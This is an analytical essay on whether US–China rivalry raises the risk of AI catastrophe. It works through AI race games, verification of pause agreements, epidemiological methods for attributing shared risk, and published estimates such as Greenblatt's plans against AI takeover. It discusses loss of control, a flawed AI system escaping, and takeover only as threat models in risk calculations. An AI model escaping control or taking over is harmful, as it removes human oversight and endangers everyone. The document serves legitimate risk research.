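The authors also use the atomic bomb to show how a race becomes more decisive. Around 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American government was spending heavily and keeping the work secret. But the United States had entered the war in December 1941, so greater enmity could also explain the change.

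### Is losing control worse than losing the race?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) uses a game to argue that it can be in a state's own interest to stop developing superintelligence. Many people argue instead that a state would be foolish to stop while its rival continued. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

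The players are two states, which may be equally capable or have one ahead of the other. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, either to race or to pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control. A pausing state that wins never loses control. The payoffs are:

- 1 for a state that wins safely.
- 1 − W for a state whose rival wins safely. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser benefits just as much) to 1 (the loser gets nothing).
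- −C for both states if the winner loses control. C can be larger than 1, which means that a catastrophe is worse than a safe win is good.

Take two equally capable states with W = 1, and the paper's lower level of technological uncertainty. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning safely, so its expected payoff is 0.5. A state that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time. If C is 1, its expected payoff from racing is

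0.82 × (0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 1) = 0.57

so it races. If C is 2, the same calculation gives 0.45 and it prefers to pause. The switch comes at a C of about 1.6. A state whose rival is racing needs a stronger reason to pause, because it would then win only 18% of the time. It pauses only if C is above about 8.9.

Rivalry affects this game mainly through W, since losing to a friendly country is less bad than losing to an enemy. If better relations lowered W from 1 to 0.7, the two thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. The table shows which outcomes are then stable, meaning neither state would gain if it alone changed its choice.

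| Cost of losing control (C) | W = 1 | W = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | both race | both race |
| 1.2 | both race | both race or both pause |
| 3 | both race or both pause | both race or both pause |
| 7 | both race or both pause | both pause |
| 10 | both pause | both pause |

The risk is 15% if both states race and zero if both pause. At a C of 0.5 or 10, better relations make no difference. At a C of 1.2, better relations make a pause possible, but each state still has to trust the other to pause too. At a C of 7, they remove the danger that the two states race only because each expects the other to.

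Roussel and colleagues infer from open letters, polls and new government safety institutes that people increasingly fear losing control of AI. Their evidence suggests that C is rising but doesn't show its value, so we can't tell which row describes the United States or China.

The word "pause" is also misleading, because a pausing state in this game still develops AI, but with complete safety, and can build superintelligence first. If both countries stopped altogether, neither would win, each country's payoff would be the value it places on the present situation, and the thresholds would be different.

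### How much depends on the payoffs?

The argument for a moratorium is closer to earlier models than it seems. On Armstrong's scale, where a safe win is worth 1 and a disaster 0, the payoffs in the moratorium game correspond to an enmity of W/(1 + C), which is only 0.1 when W = 1 and C = 9. A government that hates its rival but considers extinction far worse than defeat therefore behaves much like one that has no strong feelings about its rival. Enmity is high in these models only if a government thinks defeat would be nearly as bad as catastrophe.

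A model can also make racing inevitable by leaving catastrophe out of the payoffs. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), each state's security is its own AI capability minus its rival's capability times a "rivalry coefficient". Work on alignment slows a state down, so each does as little as it can. Each would do the same if the coefficient were zero, because it would still want more capability and would lose nothing in a catastrophe, so the model can't show that rivalry causes the race.

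*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies developing AI, although Fudenberg and Koh think the model may also apply to the United States and China. Each company can change its speed at any moment. Safety knowledge grows steadily, but more slowly than a company can develop AI at full speed. While the more advanced company is ahead of this knowledge, a disaster that ends both companies' profits could happen at any time.

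A company's profits grow with its own progress at a rate α and shrink with its rival's progress at a rate β. If safety knowledge grows at a fraction g of full speed, two cutoffs decide what can happen:

- If the danger is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies can't sustain a safe pace together.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, either racing or a safe pace can be stable.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, it is no longer stable for both companies to race under all circumstances.

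With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In the version where the danger stays constant once a company is ahead of safety knowledge, raising β to 1.5 lowers the first cutoff to 0.25 and leaves the second at 1. Companies that do each other more harm can then keep to a safe pace at a lower level of danger, because a race leaves both with less profit and so they have less to lose by slowing down together.

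In Armstrong's model, enmity never makes the race safer. The results differ partly because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, while these companies can watch each other and respond. Someone who thinks of AI development as one short race will therefore expect rivalry to do more harm than someone who thinks of it as a long contest.

All these models assume that players weigh the danger rationally. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, the volunteers did not respond measurably to a higher risk, so real decision-makers may respond less to danger than the models predict.

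### The size of the lead

A large lead can make a race safer by giving the leader time for precautions. It can also make the laggard more reckless, because a careful laggard would almost certainly lose.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, studied when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. The state that is behind waits until it has caught up if hostility is only moderate or if it isn't very capable. If hostility is high and it is capable, it may not wait. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise an earlier version of this work as finding that a larger gap between the states raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low.

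In the moratorium game, one state's lead can prevent a mutual pause. With W = 1 and C = 2, two equal states can both pause. If one state has a lead that gives it an 88% chance of winning when both pause, it will still pause, but the laggard will race because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The risk of catastrophe is then about 6%, compared with zero if both pause and 15% if two equal states both race.

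*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) found that a lead can help sustain an agreement. In its model, the follower is six months behind and at first makes most of its progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn from it, so catching up takes 12 months. A follower that has as much computing power as the leader and relies on its own research needs only 4.4 months, which leaves the leader much less time to notice cheating and respond. In the moratorium game, each state chooses only once, so it can't respond to cheating.

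In Gan's model, a safety rule can also backfire when a rival is racing. One rule slows the leader whenever its monthly risk exceeds a ceiling. With no rival, the rule lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 65%. With a rival racing at full speed, it raises the worldwide probability from 80% to 97%, because the leader slows down just as AI is becoming most dangerous and the less careful follower catches up. Another policy, which limits the leader's research and increases its safety work throughout, lowers the worldwide probability to 41%.

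### Whether the two sides can check an agreement

If inspectors could reliably detect cheating, two governments could limit AI without trusting each other, and their rivalry might add little to the risk. Rivalry would matter more without inspections, because the governments would then have to rely on trust, which rivalry weakens.

Gan's game starts with payoffs that tempt both governments to cheat. The values are invented.

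| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

Without inspections, each government does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both advance and get 1.0 instead of 2.5. With inspections, a government that discovers cheating in time can restart its own programme, and the cheater gets only 1.0. A 32% chance of timely discovery is enough to remove the temptation, because cheating is then worth

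0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 = 2.5

the same as honest cooperation. This doesn't make cheating impossible. If a government cheated anyway, it would still succeed about two times in three.

Inspections have to become more intensive over time because both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret project could catch up faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months after two years. In Gan's main example, the inspections needed would cost more than the agreement is worth to either government after about 19 months. Halving the cost of inspections delays that point to almost 32 months, and doubling it prevents an agreement from the start.

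The benefit of an agreement depends on whether the first country to reach the most advanced AI can then protect the world from the other country's AI. With a two-year mutual pause, the probability of catastrophe is 7% if it can and 79% if it can't.

Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy makes restraint harder for a similar reason. If companies use new models internally for a long time before releasing them, a company that breaks its promise can build a large lead before its rival finds out. A safe pace may then be possible only if the delay is short. This finding is compatible with Armstrong's warning about too much information, because the effect depends on what a state learns. Inspections may reveal that a rival is close behind, which can make a state hurry, but they may also reveal that the rival is keeping its promise, which can let the state slow down.

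A different kind of agreement would reward the laggard for giving up a dangerous technology. In Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), the leader shares other discoveries in return, and no outside authority is needed to enforce the deal. But when technological leadership is very valuable, the deal works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small.

### How to average over different futures

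Nobody knows which conditions will hold, so a forecaster has to average the effect of rivalry over them. Here is an invented example with four possible futures. "Sabotage is easy" means each government could stop the other's most dangerous projects, so rivalry makes both more cautious.

| Future | Probability | Risk with rivalry | Risk in the reference scenario | Effect of rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
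| AI is easy to make safe | 30% | 1% | 1% | none |
| A few years of care would decide the outcome; sabotage is hard | 30% | 40% | 20% | +20 points |
| A few years of care would decide the outcome; sabotage is easy | 20% | 10% | 20% | −10 points |
| Nobody can make AI safe in time | 20% | 90% | 90% | none |

Weighting each risk by the probability of its future gives:

P1 = 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 90 = 32.3%

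P0 = 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.2 × 90 = 28.3%

Rivalry adds 4 points to the risk on average. If it is certain to continue, the attributable fraction is 4/32.3, or about 12%. But the effect isn't 4 points in any of the four futures. There is a 50% chance that rivalry makes no difference, a 30% chance that it does great harm, and a 20% chance that it makes the world safer. A government that learned that sabotage was easy would have good reason to change its policy, but it couldn't tell that from the average.

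The overall attributable fraction should be calculated from the average risks. The fractions in the four futures are 0%, 50%, −100% and 0%, and their weighted average, −5%, would wrongly suggest that rivalry makes the world safer overall.

The example uses the same probabilities for both averages because rivalry doesn't change how hard it is to make AI safe, and we assume it doesn't change how easy sabotage is either. Other conditions may depend on rivalry. Suppose the risk is 10% if governments accept inspections and 30% if they don't, and that they would accept them in 20% of futures with rivalry and 60% of those without it. The average risk is then 26% with rivalry (P1) and 18% without it (P0). Rivalry adds these 8 percentage points entirely by making inspections less likely, so a forecaster who used the same chance of inspections in both averages would wrongly find that it adds no risk.

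## Why can the shares of different causes not simply be added?

In the table of four risks, ending the rivalry lowers the risk of AI catastrophe from 20% to 6%, so rivalry accounts for 70% of the risk. Ending corporate competition lowers it from 20% to 4%, so corporate competition accounts for 80%. These shares add up to 150%, but ending both would still leave a risk of 2%, so the two causes together account for 90%.

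Each of these percentages is correct. The sum is wrong because many of the same catastrophes count towards both shares.

### Causes that need each other

In 1976 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman described a model of how this happens. A case of disease occurs when a full set of conditions comes together. Rothman called the set a sufficient cause and each condition a component cause. Removing any one component prevents the case, unless the person also has another complete set.

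Phenylketonuria is a standard example. People with this inherited disorder can't break down phenylalanine, a substance in most foods that contain protein, and without treatment it damages their brains. The damage requires both the faulty gene and the phenylalanine. Krieger (2017) recounts in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health* that the gene therefore accounts for 100% of the damage and diet for another 100%.

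We can sort the catastrophes in the table of four risks the same way. Suppose there are 100 futures with both rivalry and corporate competition, and 20 of them end in catastrophe. Every catastrophe also needs other conditions, such as an undiscovered flaw in an AI system.

| What the catastrophe needs | Catastrophes | Prevented by ending rivalry | Prevented by ending corporate competition |
|---|---|---|---|
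| Neither cause | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Rivalry only | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Corporate competition only | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Both causes | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 20 | 14 | 16 |

Adding 14 and 16 counts the 12 catastrophes that need both causes twice. Subtracting them once leaves 18, which is 90% of the 20.

The four risks also fit other ways of sorting the catastrophes. In one future, for example, either pressure alone might be enough. Thirteen catastrophes would then need both causes, one would need only rivalry and three only corporate competition. Ending the rivalry would still prevent 14, so the shares don't depend on which sorting is correct.

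According to *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* (Mason and Tu, 2008), Rowe, Powell and Flanders gave the general explanation in 2004. Someone with more than one risk factor can avoid a disease in more than one way. Each factor's share includes every case that removing that factor would prevent, so the same case can count towards several shares, and their sum has no upper limit. If every catastrophe needed rivalry, corporate competition, a technical flaw, a weak regulator and a careless manager, each would have a share of 100%, and the five shares would add up to 500%.

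Our World in Data's *Why isn't it possible to sum up the death toll* (2023) illustrates the problem with five imaginary people who died after exposure to hepatitis C, tobacco and alcohol. Removing hepatitis C would have prevented three of the deaths, and so would removing tobacco. Removing both would have prevented four, so their joint share is 80%, although each has a share of 60%. At least two people would have lived if either one alone had been removed, so adding the two shares counts them twice.

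Shares can also add up to less than the causes' combined contribution. Suppose that either rivalry or corporate competition is enough to make companies reckless, so that the risk is 20% with one or both and 2% with neither. Ending only one of them would leave the risk at 20%, because the other would still make companies reckless. Each cause's share is therefore zero, but ending both would eliminate 90% of the risk. A government that looked only at the separate shares would wrongly conclude that neither cause was worth addressing.

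When an outcome requires two causes, removing either one is enough to prevent it. Krieger cites a 2002 report in which the World Health Organization stressed that different interventions can achieve the same goal. A government that couldn't end the rivalry could restrain its companies instead, which might still prevent the 12 catastrophes that require both causes.

### Forcing the shares to sum to 100%

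Krieger argues that scientists have known since the 1930s that the shares of different causes need not add up to 100%. Many people expect them to, and the mistake still appears in leading journals and public health programmes.

One of her examples is a table of the causes of cancer deaths in the United States, published by Richard Doll and Richard Peto in 1981. It attributed 35% of deaths to diet, 30% to tobacco and smaller shares to nine other factors, and the best estimates added up to 97%. Doll and Peto knew that one cancer can have several causes, and wrote that they hoped nobody would fall into "the trap of adding together proportions", but many readers did. When Peto published nearly the same figures in 1985, he added a total of "200 or more" and explained that the earlier sum of about 100 was a coincidence.

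County Health Rankings, an American project that compares the health of local populations, attributes 40% of health to social and economic factors, 30% to behaviour, 20% to medical care and 10% to the physical environment. Krieger objects that such figures influence how officials spend money. If people often die only when they have both poor medical care and a low income, improving either could prevent the same deaths, so shares that add up to 100% cannot show what each improvement would achieve.

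A survey that asked experts to divide 100 points among the causes of AI catastrophe would have the same defect. One expert might attribute the 12 overlapping catastrophes to rivalry, because governments could have restrained the companies, and another might attribute them to the companies, because they built the systems. The two experts would then report very different numbers even though they agreed about every risk in the table.

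Krieger also criticises people for confusing a cause's share of the cases with how much of the difference between cases it explains. In 2015 Cristian Tomasetti and Bert Vogelstein compared 31 types of cancer and found that cancer is more common in tissues whose stem cells divide more often. The number of divisions explained 65% of the variation between tissues. They concluded that most of this variation was due to bad luck, meaning random mutations, and only a third to the environment or inheritance. Many people took this to mean that luck causes two thirds of all cancer.

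Clarice Weinberg and Dmitri Zaykin replied with a thought experiment. If someone exposed the entire US population to a chemical that doubled the rate of every cancer, half of all cases would be due to the chemical. But a cause that affects all tissues equally doesn't show up in comparisons between them, so the tissues with the most cell divisions would still have the most cancer, and divisions would still explain 65% of the variation in cancer rates between tissues.

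All the leading AI companies operate while the United States and China are rivals, so comparing the companies may not show whether the rivalry adds to the risk. Even if it doubled the danger from each company, differences in management might still explain all the variation between them.

Krieger recommends estimating what a specific change would achieve. One study she cites found that a $15 minimum wage in New York City could have prevented 2,800 to 5,500 premature deaths. The researchers didn't have to decide what share of those deaths was due to poverty, smoking or poor medical care.

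### When one cause acts through another

The table treats rivalry and corporate competition as separate causes. Safety shortcuts are different, because rivalry is one of the reasons companies take them. Suppose companies take dangerous shortcuts with a probability of 80% if the rivalry continues and 40% if it ends. The risk of AI catastrophe is 20% with shortcuts and 5% without them, and rivalry affects it in no other way. Then:

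P1 = 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 17%

P0 = 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 5 = 11%

Ending the rivalry lowers the risk from 17% to 11%, so rivalry accounts for 6/17, or 35%. Ending the shortcuts lowers it from 17% to 5%, so they account for 12/17, or 71%. These shares add up to 106%, but ending both causes also leaves a risk of 5%, so their joint share is 71%. Rivalry raises the risk here only by leading companies to take shortcuts, so its whole share is already included in theirs. Of the 12 points, 6 come from shortcuts that companies take because of the rivalry and 6 from shortcuts that they would take anyway.

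Shares can overlap even when they add up to less than 100%. If the risk without shortcuts were 10% instead of 5%, rivalry would account for 22% of the risk and shortcuts for 44%. These add up to only 67%, but all of rivalry's share would still be included in the shortcuts' share.

The overlap would be only partial if rivalry also raised the risk in ways that didn't involve shortcuts. In the original example, suppose hasty military use of AI adds 2 percentage points to the risk whenever the rivalry continues. The overall risk is then 19%, and rivalry accounts for 8 of those points. The shortcuts also account for 6 of the 8, but not for the 2 from military use.

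Comparing only futures with the same level of shortcuts wouldn't solve the problem. As in the earlier example about inspections, holding a mediator constant hides any effect the distal cause has through it.

Statistically adjusting causes for one another doesn't reliably make their separate shares add up to their joint share. Mason and Tu describe a study of a childhood brain tumour in which two risk factors, birth weight and the mother's consumption of processed meat, jointly accounted for 79% of cases. After the researchers adjusted each factor for the other, the separate shares were 56% and 52%, which add up to 108%.

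### Dividing the risk between two causes

Epidemiologists have several ways to combine or divide overlapping shares. According to Columbia Public Health, no statistical test can show which is best, so the choice has to depend on what someone wants to know. The table applies the main methods to the two examples. Some figures don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Calculation | Rivalry and corporate competition | Rivalry and shortcuts |
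|---|---|---|
| Remove each cause on its own | 70% and 80% | 35% and 71% |
| Remove both | 90% | 71% |
| Remove rivalry first, then the other cause | 70%, then 20% | 35%, then 35% |
| Remove the other cause first, then rivalry | 80%, then 10% | 71%, then 0% |
| Average over both orders | 40% and 50% | 18% and 53% |

The joint fraction is the proportion of the risk that would disappear if both causes did. It is the right figure for judging a plan that would address both, such as a treaty that limits AI development by states and companies. To estimate it, a forecaster needs only the present risk and the risk with neither cause, and doesn't have to decide how much of the risk to attribute to each. Someone who knows only the two separate shares can still infer that the joint fraction is at least as large as the larger share, provided that removing the second cause as well never raises the risk.

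A cause's sequential fraction is the additional proportion of the risk that disappears when that cause is removed after others. Mason and Tu report an example from Geir Egil Eide and Olaf Gefeller, who introduced the method in 1995. In one study, smoking accounted for 41.2% of chronic cough, and smoking and workplace dust together accounted for 51.2%. The sequential fraction for dust is therefore 10% when smoking is removed first.

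Rivalry accounts for 70% of the risk if it is removed first and 10% if it is removed second, so an advocate of diplomacy and an advocate of regulation could each choose the order that suits them. The choice is less arbitrary if one of the two changes is already likely. If the US government were about to restrain its AI companies effectively, diplomats should expect to remove another 2 percentage points of risk instead of 14.

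*Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) shows that the sequential fractions add up to the joint fraction whatever order the causes are removed in. But its definition assumes the removed causes were never present, so ending a cause now could reduce the risk by less than the formula gives.

Averaging over every order in which the causes could be removed avoids having to choose one. In the table of four risks, removing rivalry lowers the risk by 14 points if it is removed first and by 2 if it is removed second, so its average is 8 points. Removing corporate competition lowers the risk by 16 or 4 points, so its average is 10. The two averages add up to 18 points, which is how much the risk falls when both causes are removed. Economists call this average the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a group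 earns by working together.

The method gives each cause the points it produces without the other and splits the remaining 12 equally, which makes rivalry's share 8 points. This split may be fair, but it doesn't predict the effect of any policy. Ending the rivalry would lower the risk by 14 points today and by 2 in a world without corporate competition.

Averages also depend on which causes the analyst lists. Suppose the 12 shared points also require weak regulation. If the analyst adds weak regulation to the list, each of the three causes gets 4 of those points, and rivalry's average falls from 8 to 6. Its share of the total risk drops from 40% to 30%, although only the list has changed.

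The average can be especially misleading for a cause that acts only through another. In the shortcut example, ending rivalry lowers the risk by 6 points if done first and by none if done second, so its average is 3. A diplomat who relied on this average would expect only half the benefit of ending the rivalry.

Ferguson and colleagues applied the method to ten risk factors for stroke, using data from the 32-country INTERSTROKE study. Ten factors can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so they used a random sample of 10,000 orders. Together the factors accounted for 88.6% of strokes. The average share for physical inactivity was 16.5% when the calculation left out its effects on other risk factors, such as blood pressure, and 19.5% when it included them. Rivalry is further removed from catastrophe than inactivity is from stroke, so leaving out its effects on companies and regulators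 could cause a much larger error.

To include such effects, the researchers had to assume that their diagram of which factors influence which was complete, with no common cause missing. They admit that it is at best a rough approximation, even though strokes are far better understood than AI catastrophes.

Mason and Tu instead divide the joint fraction along a causal chain. They assign the earliest cause its whole effect, including any effect through later causes, and assign each later cause only what is left. In their example, smoking in pregnancy can lead to low birth weight, which raises the risk of intellectual disability. They calculate how many babies would have had a low birth weight if smoking had no influence on it, and attribute only the disability among those babies to low birth weight.

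For AI, this means lowering the probability of shortcuts from 80% to the 40% expected without the rivalry. Rivalry is credited with 6 of the 17 points, and shortcuts with the 6 that don't depend on rivalry. This division is useful to someone who wants to know where a danger starts, but it would mislead a regulator, who could remove 12 points by preventing all shortcuts, including those due to rivalry.

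The method also has a separate term for interaction, which is the joint fraction minus the two shares. It is zero in the shortcut example. In the table of four risks, rivalry doesn't affect whether companies compete, so there is nothing to adjust and the calculation is

70% + 80% − 60% = 90%

The −60% is the 12 points counted in both shares. The term can also be positive. It was 19% in one of Mason and Tu's invented examples, where two risk factors together did less harm than the sum of their separate effects. The result also depends on which cause is assumed to lead to the other. If fear of losing business to Chinese companies led American companies to lobby for a tougher policy towards China, corporate competition would come before part of the rivalry, and anyone estimating the shares would have to separate that part from the rivalry that came earlier.

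### Dividing the effect of rivalry between its paths

A government that cannot end the rivalry may want to know which path from rivalry to catastrophe adds most to the risk. *Pathway-specific population attributable fractions* (O'Connell and Ferguson, 2022) proposes a way to measure this for disease. The measure is the proportion of disease that would disappear if one path from a cause were blocked while the cause and its other paths remained.

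In one analysis of the INTERSTROKE data, physical inactivity accounted for about 40% of strokes. The researchers estimated what would happen if people stayed inactive but had the blood pressure, body shape or blood fats of an active population.

| Path from inactivity to stroke | Share of strokes |
|---|---|
| Through high blood pressure | 4.2% |
| Through waist–hip ratio | 2.8% |
| Through blood fats | 2.5% |
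| Through everything else | 34% |

These shares add up to 43.5%, more than the total for inactivity, because blocking any one of several paths can prevent the same stroke. If all the other paths were already blocked, blocking the path through blood pressure would prevent only another 2.5% of strokes. Measuring each path separately therefore shows which one matters most, but it doesn't divide the total among them.

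The same overlap could occur with rivalry. Suppose that a flawed AI system escapes and causes a catastrophe only if its developer skips a test and the government has no inspectors, and that rivalry causes both failures. Restoring either safeguard would prevent the catastrophe, so the catastrophe would count towards both the path through safety work and the path through domestic rules.

A pathway-specific fraction is easiest to interpret if someone could change the mediator alone. O'Connell and Ferguson suggest that a blood-pressure drug might reproduce the effect of exercise on blood pressure, whereas nothing comparable exists for waist–hip ratio. Similarly, a law requiring months of testing before a release might reproduce the effect that removing the rivalry would have on safety work. It is harder to think of a measure that would make generals as patient as they would be without the rivalry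 while they still expected a war over Taiwan.

The researchers also had to assume that nothing they left out affected both a mediator and the disease. In an analysis of rivalry, leaving out the pace of AI progress could violate this assumption, because it could affect both a mediator and the risk of catastrophe.

The Global Burden of Disease project has a different purpose. It needs a joint total for many risks, some of which act through others. A high BMI, for example, leads to heart disease partly by raising blood pressure. The project estimates what proportion of the distal risk's effect passes through the mediator and leaves that proportion out when it combines the two. If A is the distal cause's share, B the mediator's share and m the proportion that passes through the mediator, the joint share is

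1 − (1 − A(1 − m)) × (1 − B)

In the shortcut example, all of rivalry's effect passes through shortcuts, so m is 1 and the formula gives the correct 71%. Without the adjustment, m would be 0 and the result would be 81%.

The formula is less accurate for rivalry and corporate competition. Neither acts through the other in the table, so m is 0 and the formula gives 94% instead of the correct 90%. The error arises because ending the rivalry lowers the risk by 70% when companies compete (from 20% to 6%) but by 50% when they don't (from 4% to 2%), and the formula uses 70% in both cases. A forecaster could avoid this error by directly estimating the risk with neither cause present. That would be hard for the project to do for dozens of risks, but it is feasible for someone studying two or three causes of AI catastrophe.

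### Can we compare risks with risk factors?

Ord's percentages for risks and for risk factors are comparable, as he claims, as long as each is read as the effect of removing that one risk or factor alone. By his estimates, preventing great-power war would lower existential risk by about 1.7 percentage points, and eliminating the risk from engineered pandemics would lower it by about 3.3 points, or about twice as much.

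Doing both wouldn't necessarily lower the risk by 5 points. A government at war might build biological weapons that later cause a pandemic, and eliminating the risk from engineered pandemics would already have removed that danger. If half of the 1.7 points came from pandemics, doing both would remove about 4.2 points. If all 1.7 did, doing both would remove 3.3 points, the same as eliminating the pandemic risk alone.

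Even the figures for two direct risks don't add up exactly. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of destroying humanity this century and an engineered pandemic has an independent chance of 3.3%. The chance that at least one does so is 13%. Making AI completely safe would lower this to 3.3%, a fall of 9.7 points instead of 10, because in some of the cases where AI would have destroyed humanity, a pandemic would do so anyway. This overlap is small because both risks are fairly small, but the overlap between a risk factor and the risks it acts on can be as large as the factor's entire effect.

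The risk that rivalry contributes to AI catastrophe is, by definition, part of the total risk of AI catastrophe. Suppose the total is 10% and rivalry accounts for 3 of those percentage points. A list showing AI at 10% and rivalry at 3% would be useful for comparing what removing each would achieve, but adding the rows would count the 3 points twice and give 13%.

Adding causes little error when the changes are small. Suppose one policy has a one-in-ten chance of ending the rivalry, and another has an independent one-in-ten chance of ending corporate competition. Using the table of four risks, the first lowers the expected risk by 1.4 points and the second by 1.6. These add up to 3.0 points, while the two policies together lower the risk by 2.88. The overlap is small because there is only a 1% chance that both policies succeed. Most real policies would fall far short of removing a cause completely,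 so a government comparing modest programmes can add their effects with little error, even when the full shares come to 150%.

### Shared drivers in a study of smaller wars

Overlap is harder to handle when nobody knows the size of the effects. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, August 2026) examines whether civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts outside great-power war add much to catastrophic risk as AI advances. It considers three ways they could: by leading to a war between great powers, by helping terrorists carry out catastrophic attacks, and by making a loss of control over AI more likely. The first two cover more than AI catastrophe, because they include wars and attacks in which AI plays only a minor part.

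For direct escalation to a great-power war, the paper multiplies four quantities: how often smaller wars occur, how often great powers join opposite sides, how often this creates pressure to escalate, and how often attempts to calm the crisis fail. Multiplying along a single chain doesn't count anything twice if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, but adding the results of different chains can.

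The spread of military AI is part of several paths to catastrophe. In Ukraine, an AI system called Avengers flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. Such successes may lead great powers to speed up their own programmes, and the technology may also reach armed groups that could use it for terrorism. Adding these dangers as if they were independent would count the spread of the technology twice. The paper lists four other variables that several paths share: the quality of information in a crisis, the time leaders have to decide, how threatened great powers feel, and the erosion of international norms.

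The paths can also reinforce each other. If AI makes an armed group more capable, the governments that support or oppose it have more at stake and may intervene more deeply. Considering each path separately therefore understates the total danger, while counting a shared driver twice overstates it. Kempkey and colleagues don't try to determine which error is bigger, but they list the shared drivers in an appendix so that readers can see where double-counting might occur.

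This is reasonable given the evidence they had. Their ratings, such as "somewhat likely", express their confidence that a factor will increase, not the size of the increase, so they had no amounts to subtract. For loss of control, they didn't attempt even a rough calculation, because it would have suggested more precision than the evidence allowed. The drawback is that readers can't tell whether the paths together are more or less dangerous than the separate assessments suggest.

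Rivalry between the United States and China can contribute to the risk through several other causes. Kempkey and colleagues point out that arms races have been most dangerous between countries that were already rivals. Rivals may also arm opposite sides in a smaller war, which can make them more suspicious of each other. Any risk that smaller wars create by leading to great-power war is already part of great-power war's share, just as rivalry's share was part of the shortcuts' share. Separate estimates for rivalry, great-power war and smaller wars would therefore overlap, and their sum could be much larger than the risk that removing all three would eliminate.

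Kempkey and colleagues use the shared drivers mainly to decide what deserves attention. For example, reliable communication between governments in a crisis could make a proxy war less likely to escalate and reduce mistrust between great powers. A government can see the value of improving it without deciding how much of the risk to assign to each path.

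## What numbers have been published, and what do they imply?

Calculating an attributable fraction requires two risks, P for the world as it is and P0 for a reference scenario. Most people who publish a number for AI catastrophe give only P, which the AI industry calls p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes p(doom) as shorthand for a best guess, since there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Rivalry's contribution can't be calculated from P alone. If P is 20%, P0 could still be anything from 0% to 100%, so the fraction could be anything from 100% down to −400%.

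A few people have published enough to calculate a fraction of the risk of AI catastrophe, though none of them asked exactly how much rivalry contributes. Numerical estimates about great-power war are easier to find but less informative about AI.

### Estimates for war

*Great power conflict*, an 80,000 Hours guide for people choosing a career, estimates a 0.05% to 2% chance of an existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century, a 40-fold range. It also gives about a one-in-three chance of a great-power war before 2050. It starts from the historical rate of about two great-power wars per century over the past 500 years. At a steady 2% a year, the chance of at least one such war in the next 80 years would be 80%. The long peace since 1945 suggests that the annual chance may have fallen, but even at 2% there was a one-in-five chance of 80 years without such a war.

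A 2022 model of existential risk from great-power war multiplies the probabilities of the steps along separate paths to disaster, such as nuclear winter or the invention of worse weapons. It gives about a 35% chance of a serious war between great powers by 2100 and a 1–2% chance of an existential disaster due to such a war, which implies that 3–6% of these wars would end in disaster. The author expected further research to change some of the inputs by a factor of ten.

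Most paths from rivalry to AI catastrophe begin with international tension in peacetime, which neither estimate includes. The guide imagines a "tension metre" and argues that the world is "quite a bit more dangerous" when the reading is high, partly because governments may neglect safety to develop technology faster, but it gives no figure for the added danger. The 2022 model deliberately leaves tension out because its effects seemed too uncertain. Tension makes cooperation harder and speeds up work on dangerous weapons, but it may also speed up work on defences, and countries that don't cooperate are less likely to all adopt the same mistaken policy.

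The part these estimates leave out could easily be larger than the part they cover. Ord puts the risk from AI this century at 10%. If tension raised that risk by a fifth, it would add 2 percentage points, as much as the guide's highest estimate for war itself.

### Greenblatt's five plans

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, comes closer to the question. It describes five situations that differ in how much political will there is to prevent AI from taking over, and therefore in how much time there is for safety work. In the fifth, which the title leaves out, there is almost no plan (Plan E).

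| Plan | Who makes the effort | Time or resources for safety | Risk of AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, with strong international cooperation | 10 years | 7% |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | between A and E |
| C | The leading AI company | its lead of 2–9 months | between A and E |
| D | A small team inside a company | a limited amount of computing power | between A and E |
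| E | Almost nobody | almost none | 75% |

Moving from Plan E, the worst case, to Plan A, the best, would remove 68 of the 75 percentage points of risk, or 91%. However, the world may not be heading for Plan E. The overall risk, P, is the average risk across all five plans, weighted by how likely each plan is. P is therefore between 7% and 75%, so with Plan A as the reference scenario, the attributable fraction is between 0% and 91%.

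Let P be the overall risk. If the risk under Plan A is 7%, the fraction of P that the plan would remove is 30% when P is 10%, 65% when P is 20%, and 80% when P is 35%. Anyone who accepts the 7% and puts P above 14% must therefore conclude that Plan A would remove most of the risk.

Greenblatt concludes that people should mainly try to advance Plans C and D. This suggests he takes those situations seriously, but we can't infer how likely he thinks they are. He might favor work on these plans because the situations are likely or because the work would achieve a lot.

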